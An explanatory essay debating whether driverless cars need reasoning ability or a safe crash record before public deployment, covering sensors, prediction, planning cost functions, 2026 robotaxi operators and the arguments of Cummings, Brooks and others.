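# Must a Computer Be Able to Reason Before It Is Trusted to Drive?

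## The dispute, and how a driverless car works

A driverless car is driven on public roads by a computer, with no human driver inside. In the autumn of 2025, some driverless cars run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, stopped or began to stop for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The software had determined that the car might be in the bus's way and should move.

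Waymo described the fault, which caused no collisions, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer tells the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about a defect and its remedy. The car faced a tradeoff between keeping clear of the bus and protecting any child who might cross in front of it. In Waymo's words, the system "reasoned that it should proceed". People disagree about whether such software reasons at all, and about whether it must be able to before it is trusted to drive. Reasoning here means working out what to do from the facts of a situation when no stored rule or practised response settles it.

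Some engineers and critics think no computer should control a car on public roads until it can judge unfamiliar situations and decide sensibly which aim to put first when aims conflict. An unfamiliar situation is one that the designers did not foresee and the training data did not cover. Even ordinary things in a new combination can create one. People who hold this view want evidence about how the system makes its decisions, and a good record so far would not satisfy them.

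Others would judge a driver by its record. They consider a fleet fit to drive on given roads if it crashes less often and less severely than human drivers do there, however its software works. Most of them also think the record already justifies driverless service in limited places and conditions, and they usually cite Waymo's published crash figures. This is a separate claim, since someone could accept the record as the right standard and still think it is too short.

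### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how much of the driving the machine does and who must step in when it fails. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. Level 1 adds continuous help with either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does. A Level 2 system handles both steering and speed, but the human must watch the road throughout and correct mistakes. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the human may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system drives within its approved conditions without needing anyone to take over, and stops the car by itself if it cannot continue. Level 5 would do the same without limits of place or weather, but no company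 runs such a service.

Driverless taxis are Level 4. Their hardware and software, which engineers call an automated driving system, do all the driving within stated conditions, with no human at the wheel.

Level 2 driver assistance is a different case because its safety record reflects both the software and the human driver. If the software misreads a junction and the human brakes in time, no crash is recorded, which makes the software look safer than it is on its own. The main worry with such systems is whether people keep paying attention. Without a human driver, the software has to catch its own mistakes, including continuing to drive in situations it can't handle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They argue that the established test programmes for human-driven cars are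 inadequate at Levels 4 and 5 because they check whether a particular feature, such as automatic emergency braking, works in a set scenario, but don't examine how the car drives as a whole.

Product names make it harder to tell driver assistance from driverless operation. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that customers must supervise, but the company's driverless taxis run on an unsupervised version of the same software, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). An evaluator can learn something about that software from supervised miles, but they cannot replace driverless miles.

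### From sensors to control

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 mph along a street where a delivery van has parked half in the lane. A cyclist is riding between the car and the van.

In a driverless car, cameras supply colour and detail, radar measures distance and speed and works in poor visibility, and lidar scans the scene with laser pulses to build a three-dimensional map of points. Waymo and Zoox use all three sensors, while Tesla relies on cameras.

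Perception software turns those signals into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels, such as a stationary van or a cyclist 40 metres ahead moving at 12 mph. It also works out where the car itself is. Mistakes at this stage deprive the later stages of information they need. Zoox recalled its software in July 2026 after one of its robotaxis struggled to detect heavy smoke at an emergency scene, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to launch paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

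Prediction software then estimates what each road user will do over the next few seconds. Sensors cannot detect intentions, so the software produces a set of guesses, each with a probability. It might give a 70% chance that the cyclist will swing out around the van and a 30% chance that the cyclist will brake behind it.

The planner chooses the car's path and speed. It compares candidates, such as dropping back behind the cyclist or moving out early to pass both cyclist and van. Many systems score them with a cost function, a formula that adds up weighted penalties for risk, delay, rule-breaking and discomfort. Passing might save four seconds but add considerable risk if the cyclist does swing out. The weights, set by engineers or learned from data, determine how the planner trades time against risk.

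Control software converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects for things like a slope or a wet surface. The whole loop runs many times a second, so the car can drop a plan halfway through if the cyclist does something unexpected.

A change to one part of this chain can cause a bad decision in a later part. Waymo's cars had long had features for keeping out of the way of buses, and the school bus fault appeared only after engineers changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour.

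Most of the argument about reasoning concerns prediction and planning. Liu and colleagues use the term "behavioural safety" for what is at stake there, and define it as the absence of unreasonable risk from a car's unsafe responses to, and interactions with, the traffic around it. In their example, a human driver cuts in sharply. Even if the automated car has no broken parts and detects the manoeuvre perfectly, it still has to choose between braking and changing lane, and braking hard could cause the vehicle behind to hit it. They also include choices made well before any danger, such as not lingering in another driver's blind spot.

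Real systems often depart from this outline. Some developers train a single neural network to handle most or all of the steps from sensor input to driving path, an approach they call end-to-end. Liu and colleagues describe such models as black boxes whose failures are hard to predict. When a system with separate modules makes a bad decision, an investigator can check the perception module's output and how the planner scored its options, but an end-to-end network may leave no such intermediate record.

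### Operating domain, fallback and remote assistance

A Level 4 car does not have to cope with every road, and it does not have to cope entirely alone.

A driverless car's operating domain, called the "operational design domain" in the standards, is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and times in which it has approval to drive. Companies usually start with a small domain and widen it. Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles within a single week in October, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). The range of weather and hours can widen too. Waymo's newer taxi, the Ojai, is better equipped for snowy roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval* (2026), and Tesla has been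 extending the hours of its Austin service towards round-the-clock operation. A domain can also shrink. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market in November 2026 after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

The area a company lists in a regulatory filing may be much larger than the area its cars serve. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's latest filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. Hubbard treats the increase as a statement of intent, since the filing does not show where the rides took place.

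The fallback is what the car does when it cannot continue. Usually it slows, stops or pulls over, and the standards call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". Some risk remains, because a car that stops in a live lane can block traffic or a fire engine. When NHTSA let Zoox put vehicles without human controls into commercial service, it required extra reports on crashes and on inappropriate stops in the road, according to Reuters.

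In remote assistance, people at a distance respond to the car's requests for help or suggest a path, while the car keeps control of its own steering and braking. In remote driving, a person steers from afar and the computer is no longer the driver. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, noted that some of Tesla's earlier rides had been linked to remote human drivers, so readers may want to ask which arrangement a company uses. Waymo routinely uses remote assistance. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops for it in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles and four for every 100 rides. Driverless service therefore still relies on human judgement fairly often, and how much that matters depends on what the requests are about.

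### Who runs driverless services at the end of 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that the company serves 15 markets and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. The forecasting company FutureSearch traces the weekly figure back to late March 2026, and a Waymo spokesperson repeated it as "over half a million" on 17 November.

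Hubbard's analysis gives more recent figures for California: 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, and 33.3 million miles between July and September, 47.9% of them without a passenger. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed a Bloomberg breakdown of the fleet from around the same time, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens in newer cities such as Denver. Bonk put the whole fleet at about 4,000 cars. On these figures, California would have a little over half of Waymo's cars, and if those elsewhere are similarly busy, the national total is probably well above 500,000 rides a week by now.

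Tesla is growing quickly from a small base. On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where it runs robotaxis with no safety monitor in the car, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Most of this service began with ordinary Model Y cars. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, started public rides in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November. Teslarati reports that Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy one, with the first deliveries due in December, which would put driverless cars in private hands. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the fleet had passed a million unsupervised miles by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July. Waymo's cars covered a million miles about every three days that summer in California alone.

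Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a carriage-like vehicle with facing seats and no driver's controls. It began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026 but kept them free in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reported that it had carried more than half a million riders in total. Its federal exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. In November it began driving in Atlanta, but not yet with public riders, according to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* (2026). *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reported that service there started with rides for employees.

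Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go in China. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported a presence in 30 cities by October and about 34 million autonomous kilometres between July and September. That is about 21 million miles worldwide, less than Waymo drove in California over the same months. "Autonomous" is a broader term than "driverless". In August, Baidu (2026) reported a total of over 350 million autonomous kilometres, over 240 million of them fully driverless, which implies that a safety operator was aboard for close to a third of the distance. Some of the cities are still test sites. In July, Baidu (2026) announced that its cars had begun trials in the London borough of Brent with safety operators on board, and that it hoped to take public riders from 2027. In the same announcement, it reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides for the first quarter of 2026, or roughly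 250,000 a week.

Pony.ai, another Chinese company, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims to have 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year, according to am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*. It charges for driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, as *Pony AI Aktie* (2026) reported. Its operating area in Guangzhou is now one connected zone of more than 1,000 square kilometres.

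Anyone deciding whether to trust a driverless car must first decide whether it has to show an ability to reason or a safe driving record. They must then find out how the car weighs one risk against another, judge whether particular choices were reasonable, and test the car in situations it has not encountered. They must also set limits on where it drives, arrange human help, and compare its crashes with those of human drivers. They can then grant, narrow or withdraw permission to drive.

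## Deciding what must be shown: an ability to reason, or a safe record

Both standards have serious defenders, who disagree on fewer points than one might expect. Listing the premises of each argument makes those points easier to find.

### The case for requiring reasoning

People who want a computer to reason before it drives among the public rely on four premises:

1. Open roads keep producing unfamiliar situations.
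2. Handling those situations safely takes judgement about which aim should give way, often with information missing.
3. Present driving systems lack that judgement.
4. Nobody should have to share the road with a driver that lacks it.

If all four are true, no such system belongs on public roads yet, however few crashes it has had.

Mary "Missy" Cummings has developed this argument furthest. She is a former US Navy fighter pilot and NHTSA senior safety adviser who now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) distinguished bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from what the senses take in, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill the gaps. A driver who sees fragments of a lane line on a snowy road uses top-down reasoning to infer where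 the rest of it runs. In her account, machine learning does only the bottom-up part. It finds patterns in tens of thousands of examples but cannot reason about cause, so a small change in the scene can make it fail.

She ranked driving tasks from least to most uncertain. Keeping between lane lines is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign means applying a rule. Recognising a stop sign behind overgrown leaves takes knowledge. Making sense of several contradictory road signs takes expertise, because no rule settles which one to obey. Computers do well at skills and get worse as the uncertainty grows. Since most driving involves little uncertainty, a company can give an impressive demonstration on sunny, well-marked roads with software that isn't ready for anything harder.

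Her example of a failure further up is a 2017 crash in Las Vegas. A lorry driver backed up slowly to get more room, expecting the vehicle behind to do the same. That vehicle was a driverless shuttle, which had no rule for the situation and could not drive in reverse. Human drivers resolve situations like this every day by negotiating with each other.

Cummings also thought companies were overrating the maturity of their technology. On NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness, a level 6 prototype has worked in a relevant environment and a level 7 prototype has worked in a realistic one. She put driverless cars at level 6 because their sensors and software were still changing and the cars could not handle many conditions. She concluded that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems "without significant human oversight".

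After her time at NHTSA, she argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that driving software makes statistical guesses and cannot assess whether a guess is good enough to act on. In June 2022 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed, began a left turn between two cars, then braked and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The software had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, though the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius went straight and hit the Cruise car, injuring people in both vehicles.

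Her view has changed little since. In February, she warned in Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) that developers were not testing enough, and that using simulated data both to build and to check their simulators would lead to deaths. In August, she discussed plans for driverless taxis in Washington, D.C., in Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026). She called uncertainty the kryptonite of AI. She thought things would "probably go okay" on a normal day, but that motorcades, protests and road closures would cause traffic jams unlike any the city had seen. In September, she said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that no car is truly self-driving, because they all have remote operators "babysitting" them.

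The roboticist Rodney Brooks comes to a similar view from everyday cases. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), he described the narrow one-way streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where one stopped vehicle blocks the road. What the driver behind should do depends on why it has stopped. A soft toot will usually move someone who is texting, but any toot is rude if a carer is helping a frail person out of the car. A rubbish truck will stop again every few yards, so the driver should take the next side street, but a delivery truck will probably go some way before its next stop. One morning roadworks closed the only legal way out of Brooks's street, and he had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. He suspected that people would end up wanting cars "as intelligent as a human".

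In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) added an encounter with an empty Waymo car from November 2025. A FedEx truck had parked on the steep hill outside his house, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. The Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past, and Brooks had to walk straight at it three times to make it back up. It eventually turned round and left, with help, he inferred, from a remote human. He thought any human driver would have worked out that the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned round.

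Brooks still thinks Waymo has a fair chance of succeeding, and that the number to watch is how often humans have to intervene. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one, though he pointed out that it still had people in the loop. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more pessimistic. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, he called unusual circumstances a serious problem that remained unsolved after a hundred billion dollars of investment.

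Neither Cummings nor Brooks argues for the fourth premise in its full strength. *Driving Intelligence*, a book by a computer scientist and a management consultant, comes closest. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted one of them as saying that if a drug trial had led to as many deaths as trials of automated vehicles have, it would surely have been halted. The quoted author does not accept the reply that human drivers would have killed people anyway.

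### The case for relying on the record

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. What protects people on the road is a driver's reliability, meaning how rarely and how mildly it crashes.
2. An ability to reason does not guarantee reliability, since human drivers can reason and still crash through drink, fatigue and inattention.
3. People already trust machines that do not reason in other jobs where a failure can kill.
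4. Limits on where and when a system drives can remove the hardest cases.

It follows that a system which crashes less than people do, within its limits, is fit to drive there.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, argued that the standard should be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags. He said officials should judge by consistent data over millions of miles and not overreact to a single viral video.

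The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin makes the case with medical comparisons. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that American road deaths are like losing a plane full of people every day, and that the country would have declared war on a disease with that toll. In a newspaper essay that Schneier quoted, he recalled that researchers end a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. In California Sun's *Professor William Riggs on why we fear Waymos more than bad drivers* (2026), Riggs, a professor of engineering and management, complains that society tolerates carnage by human drivers while holding driverless cars to an impossible standard.

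Waymo also takes this side, and has a commercial interest in doing so. Axios reported that when Cummings criticised the industry's testing in February, the company responded with its crash figures. Its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana has said that only overwhelming evidence over time can persuade sceptical communities. She also set a higher standard than matching human drivers, saying in The Stanford Daily's *Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles* (2026) that "safe enough" isn't good enough.

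### Three senses of "reason"

People in this dispute use "reason" in at least three senses, all narrower than working out what to do when no rule settles it.

Some people take reasoning to mean deliberating in explicit steps: listing the options, considering the reasons for each, and choosing. A planner that scores candidate paths with a cost function does something like this many times a second, while a person who swerves around a dog does not.

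Reasoning can also mean behaving as if one had weighed competing aims. An observer can test for this by changing the facts and watching whether the behaviour changes to match. If a car pulls forward to clear the way for a bus, but waits when the bus's red lights are flashing and a child might cross, it is responding to the right considerations, whatever happens inside the software.

In a third sense, reasoning means being able to justify a choice. The driver, or someone answerable for the driver, can state the reasons that actually led to the choice, and other people can check them.

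A car can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the school bus cases, Waymo could explain afterwards what its software had determined, in terms that read like deliberation. But the cars drove on while the bus's lights were flashing, which a driver who gave proper weight to a crossing child would not have done.

Cummings's argument requires a car to respond to the right considerations in situations nobody has rehearsed. It cannot require explicit steps, because she puts expert intuition, which she describes as fast and frugal, at the top of her ladder, and nobody has time to deliberate at length when a lorry rolls backwards. People who rely on the safety record need the same behaviour, at least in the situations the car actually meets, because a fleet that got common tradeoffs wrong would soon have a bad record. Both sides therefore want the same kind of reasoning, but they disagree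 about how far beyond familiar situations it has to extend and how anyone could tell whether it does.

Neither argument strictly depends on justification, although investigators need it after a crash. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* leaves justification to people. It argues that cars have no moral agency and that ordinary human ethical choices can deal with much of the problem, so there is little need to teach machines ethics.

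### Unfamiliar situations, and whether caution is enough

Hardly anyone disputes that self-driving cars will keep meeting unfamiliar situations on open roads. Witnesses have seen Waymo cars drive onto train tracks and into the middle of an armed police standoff, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. Even Brad, an optimist who debated Brooks in the comments under his 2017 essay, agreed. Brad had just attended a conference on testing self-driving cars, and he expected fleets to build up thousands of human lifetimes of experience. Developers would copy every unusual situation into a simulator and run a thousand variants of it. He thought the number of troublesome situations would shrink without reaching zero, and that this would be good enough because "humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them." Brooks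 replied that the teams he spoke to expected the rare cases to take a long time to work through, though neither he nor Brad doubted that the problems could eventually be solved.

Safety depends on how often such situations arise and how badly they end. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets something truly unfamiliar once every 10,000 miles, mishandles one such case in ten, and injures someone in one of every hundred cases it mishandles. It would cause one injury every 10 million miles, or about three per quarter at the rate Waymo now drives in California. A human driver might do better or worse.

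Those injuries would also appear in the fleet's crash record. This is a good reply to the objection that a record covers only easy driving, since cars on open roads have already met many situations their designers did not foresee. But a record covers only what has happened so far, and some events are new because of their scale. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars first asked staff for confirmation. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo's explanation, which Brooks reproduced, was that the procedure had worked in smaller outages. Its success in those outages did not show what would happen in a large one.

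The claim that unfamiliar situations require judgement is too broad, because caution is often enough. A car that cannot make sense of a scene can slow down, stop and wait, which Cummings called an important safety feature in IEEE Spectrum. But the Cruise car was in the path of the Prius because it had decided to stop. Stopping does little harm on a quiet street but may be the worst choice in an intersection or on a railway line. To tell these situations apart, a car has to judge which aim should give way, so even a very cautious car needs some judgement.

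### How much judgement present systems have

Cummings wrote in 2021 that machine learning could not use context to fill in missing information. Language models now do that routinely, but only tests of a particular car can show whether its software can do so in the second or two that traffic allows.

Her claim that probability estimates fall short of judgement holds up better, and the Cruise crash helps show why. Let *p* be the probability that the oncoming car turns. If the Cruise car finishes its own turn, the probability of a collision is *p*. If it stops in the other car's path, the probability is 1 − *p*. If the two collisions would be equally bad, stopping is better only when *p* is more than one half. At the Prius's speed *p* was close to zero, so the Cruise car should have kept going. But a planner given an estimate of 0.8 would stop without making any error in its arithmetic.

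The weighing in such a case is sound, but the estimate is wrong. The software lacked a simple check on the estimate, which was whether a car at that speed could make the turn. Engineers can add that check, so the crash is evidence of a fault in Cruise's software, not of a limit on all software. Cummings worries about errors for which nobody has thought to add a check. A person who gets an implausible answer can often sense that something is wrong. A driving system would need some equivalent, such as a reliable signal that its predictions no longer make sense.

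Brooks's encounter with the Waymo car gives a rough idea of how driverless vehicles have changed. The Las Vegas shuttle could not back up, and Cummings thought that even simple alternative plans would stay beyond such systems for the foreseeable future. Eight years later, the Waymo car backed up and gave way to a man on foot. It then tried the same gap twice more, as though it had learned nothing from the first attempt. This is one witness's account, and he was guessing about what the car had detected and about the remote help. If he read it correctly, the car could yield to an obstacle without being able to work out why it was there.

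Her readiness rating also needs updating. A Waymo spokesman told Colorado Politics that the company has now given more than 20 million fully autonomous rides, and a service of that size is hard to call a prototype demonstration. Her other test of maturity was that hardware and software should have settled into a stable form. She still has a point there, because the school bus fault appeared after a software change, in cars that already had a long record.

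The evidence supports a weaker premise than the original. Present systems have some of the judgement that unfamiliar situations call for, but it is patchy, and outsiders have few ways to measure it. This is a reason to demand better measurement, but it doesn't by itself rule out driverless service.

### Who may be exposed to the risk

Societies accept some risk from drivers' poor judgement and try to limit it. Taken literally, the premise that nobody should have to share the road with a driver who lacks judgement would also bar learners and many licensed drivers from driving.

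The comparison with drug trials does not support the strict version. Researchers do not stop a cancer drug trial just because patients die. They compare deaths among people who take the drug with deaths among people who do not. Slotkin uses the same comparison to argue for faster expansion, and on this point medical practice supports judging by the record. However, patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi has not. Pedestrians have not agreed to the risk from human drivers either, but they may reasonably object to a new risk that a company imposes for profit.

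Cummings's conclusion is milder. She warned in 2021 that demanding perfection could deprive people of the technology's benefits, and she allowed for slow driverless shuttles in protected places. In IEEE Spectrum she called it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause, and asked regulators to set operating boundaries and issue permits accordingly. An evaluator could accept nearly everything she says and still approve a limited service with human oversight.

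Brooks (2017), in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, guessed that people would never accept driverless cars causing anything close to the present number of road deaths, and would delay the technology instead. Riggs thinks such an attitude is a mistake. Brooks was only predicting it, and people's insistence on a standard would not show that the standard is right.

### Human drivers and other trusted machines

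Human crashes show that an ability to reason is not enough for safe driving, but not that it is unnecessary. Someone who wants cars to reason can point out that drink and fatigue cause crashes by impairing judgement.

Still, a computer has the advantage of never drinking or tiring, and Cummings's own research shows how large that advantage may be. Her team measured people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator. She told Physics Today that, on average, the activity fell after about 20 minutes, even though the people were in charge of the car. An ability to reason that lapses this easily offers less protection than one might assume.

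Advocates of automation often overstate their case by claiming that human error causes 94% of crashes. Cummings noted in IEEE Spectrum that NHTSA, which published the figure, described the driver's error as the last event in a chain and warned against treating it as the cause. Bad lighting or road design may have come earlier in the chain. Automation also moves some human error from drivers to programmers, and the resulting mistakes can be odd. Domonoske (2026) observed in *Are robotaxis finally here?* that robotaxis avoid common human faults such as speeding but make "weirder mistakes". She added that the insurance institute had compared Waymo's cars with all human drivers, including very bad ones, and that many safety experts would prefer a comparison with professionals or with people driving well.

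Aircraft are the usual example of machines that people trust without asking whether they reason. In a 2017 talk reported by GeekWire, Cummings said that she and her fellow Navy pilots had to hold up their hands before takeoff to show that they were not interfering with the computer, which did the job better than they could. She also said that airline pilots take control for only three to seven minutes of a normal flight.

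They also take control in emergencies. Her example was Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after it hit a flock of geese. She thought it unclear whether a computer could have made the same decisions. The sky is also simpler than a street, since an airliner does not travel close beside 50 people who are steering while on their phones. And people died while aviation was coming to trust computers. During the three years she flew the F-18, an average of one person a month died, and she told Physics Today that all of the deaths were due to problems between pilots and the new automation.

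The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a safety record. Versions of the 737 had flown for more than fifty years when Boeing installed new control software in the MAX. Cummings argues that the software was far from ready, but people assumed the aircraft's long history covered it too. Regulators grounded the aircraft. Driverless cars get new software far more often than airliners do, so an evaluator has to ask how much of a car's record still applies after each change.

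Driverless trains come closer to being trusted with nobody aboard, but they run on their own tracks. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks noted that glass walls and doors keep airport passengers away from the rails. When readers objected that some automated railways have open platforms, he answered that those lines depend on staff. London's Docklands Light Railway has an attendant on each train to control the doors, and staff monitor Vancouver's stations through an average of 23 cameras per station.

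These machines show that people can sensibly trust something that does not reason. But that trust rested only partly on a good record. It also rested on a person standing by or a barrier that kept surprises out, and a robotaxi on a city street has less of both.

Limits on use can partly replace the barrier. A company can keep its cars out of snow or off freeways, and Brad advised avoiding roads the car could not handle. Brooks replied that such roads were unavoidable in his neighbourhood. Limits work best against difficulties confined to a known place, time or kind of weather. They do little about a delivery truck with a long load, which can turn up on any street.

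### What reasoning would tell an evaluator

Some people want a driver to be able to reason even if reasoning doesn't make it safer. One philosophical objection to machines that make life-and-death choices is that they cannot act for the right reasons, even when they do the right thing. Someone who applies this objection to cars would not be satisfied by even a perfect crash record.

Cummings and Brooks want a car to be able to reason because that would be evidence of how it will handle events it has not yet encountered. Nearly all their examples are of crashes, near misses and blocked streets, and they would presumably lose interest in how a car reasons if these stopped happening.

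The ordinary driving test relies on the common sense that people bring from the rest of their lives. An examiner watches a learner with almost no driving record for less than an hour, then allows that person to drive in situations the test never covered, such as a burst water main or a runaway horse. Nobody can assume that software has this common sense, so approving a computer to drive requires much more evidence than licensing a teenager. That evidence can come from a long record of safe driving, tests on situations the computer's developers have not rehearsed, or an account of its decision-making that lets outsiders predict where it will fail.

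If reasoning matters as evidence, findings can change minds on both sides. Brooks has already named the rate of human intervention as his measure. If that rate kept falling as Waymo entered stranger and busier cities, and injuries stayed low, his argument that the cars need human-like intelligence would be much weaker. Cummings would want independent tests showing that the cars can cope with uncertainty they were not trained on. Washington, with its motorcades and road closures, would be a fair test of her prediction about traffic jams.

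People who rely on the record should change their minds if serious crashes begin to cluster in situations that an ordinary driver handles easily, or if crash rates jump whenever a fleet moves to a new city or changes its software. They should also reconsider if the cars turn out to do worse than sober, attentive drivers. A single bad crash should sway them less, as Adkins says, unless investigators find a fault that every car in the fleet shares.

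## Finding out how the car weighs one risk against another

Driving software constantly makes tradeoffs, whether or not that counts as reasoning. A car that waits for a stopped bus accepts a delay to reduce the risk to the people getting off. An evaluator who knows how the software makes these choices can predict some of its mistakes and judge whether a fix is likely to keep working. The choices depend on what the car has detected, so the examination starts with the sensors.

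### What each sensor can and can't detect

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that reaches each pixel. Of the three main sensors, only the camera can read a sign or tell a red lamp from an unlit one, so a car relies on its cameras to detect the flashing lights of a school bus. A single image may catch the lights while they are off, so the software has to compare several images in a row. Cameras don't measure distance directly, and software has to estimate it, for example from an object's apparent size or from the difference between two cameras' views. Low sun, darkness, fog and a dirty lens make the picture worse.

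Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes to find an object's distance. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo and a receding one lowers it, so radar also measures how fast the distance is changing. Radio waves get through fog and rain well, but they give a coarse picture, so a cyclist close to a van may not show up separately. Bridges, manhole covers and guard rails return echoes too. If engineers filter out echoes from stationary objects to prevent constant false alarms, they may also filter out a stopped lorry.

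Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses and can locate a surface to within a few centimetres, by day or night. The points it measures are spread more thinly at a distance, so a pedestrian far down the road may show up as only a handful of them. Fog, smoke, spray and heavy rain scatter the pulses, black surfaces reflect little, and glass may return nothing. No sensor on the car can reliably detect a child standing behind a parked van.

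Since the sensors have different weaknesses, engineers often combine them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, recommended that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any object. If a camera system and a lidar system each missed one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Heavy rain can impair both at once, so in reality they would both miss a pedestrian more often than that.

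In *Are We There Yet?*, Cummings called self-driving by vision alone "a non-starter". Tesla's camera-based robotaxis show that such cars can operate, but they have not yet driven enough miles to show how safe they are.

### Turning detections into probabilities

Software links detections from one moment to the next and builds a track for every object, with a position, a speed and a margin of error for each. Prediction software then estimates what each object may do.

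Bayes' rule is the basic way to revise such an estimate when new evidence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of cars in a certain position cut into the next lane. Of those that cut in, 60% drift towards the line beforehand, and of those that stay put, 5% drift anyway. When the software detects a drift, the chance that the car will cut in becomes

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

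Many current systems use a neural network trained on recorded traffic instead of writing out this sum, but they too produce probabilities.

An evaluator can check these probabilities against events. If the software gives 10,000 cars a 10% chance of cutting in, about 1,000 of them should do so. Rare events, which are often the ones that matter most, are much harder to check because the software may need many thousands of encounters before even a few of them happen. The Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon, interviewed in *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* (Davey, 2017), warned that putting the chance of a cut-in at 0.01 when it is really 0.1 could lead to a fatal decision. The obvious remedy is to model more of the scene, but Ermon said that every added variable makes the best decision harder to compute.

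### Adding up the costs

A planner that uses a cost function generates many candidate paths, each with its own speeds, and throws out those the car can't physically follow. For each remaining path, it multiplies the penalty the cost function assigns to each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adds up the results. The car takes the path with the lowest total.

In an invented example, a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing. Engineers have scored the harm that passing it risks at 10,000, and the software estimates the probability of that harm at 0.001, so the expected harm of passing is 10. The delay from waiting has a score of 5, which is lower, so the car waits.

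Now the engineers add a penalty of 10 for blocking a bus, since they don't want their cars to hold up public transport. If the car is in a bus's way, the penalty for waiting rises to 15, so the car goes, even though nobody lowered the weight it gives to children's safety.

The result also depends on the probability *q* that the software assigns to the car being in the way. The penalty for waiting is 5 + 10*q*, and the car goes whenever *q* is above one half.

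| What the planner has to work with | Cost of passing | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for blocking a bus | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| Penalty of 10, car certainly blocking | 10 | 15 | Pass |
| Penalty of 10, 20% chance of blocking | 10 | 7 | Wait |
| Penalty of 10, 80% chance of blocking | 10 | 13 | Pass |

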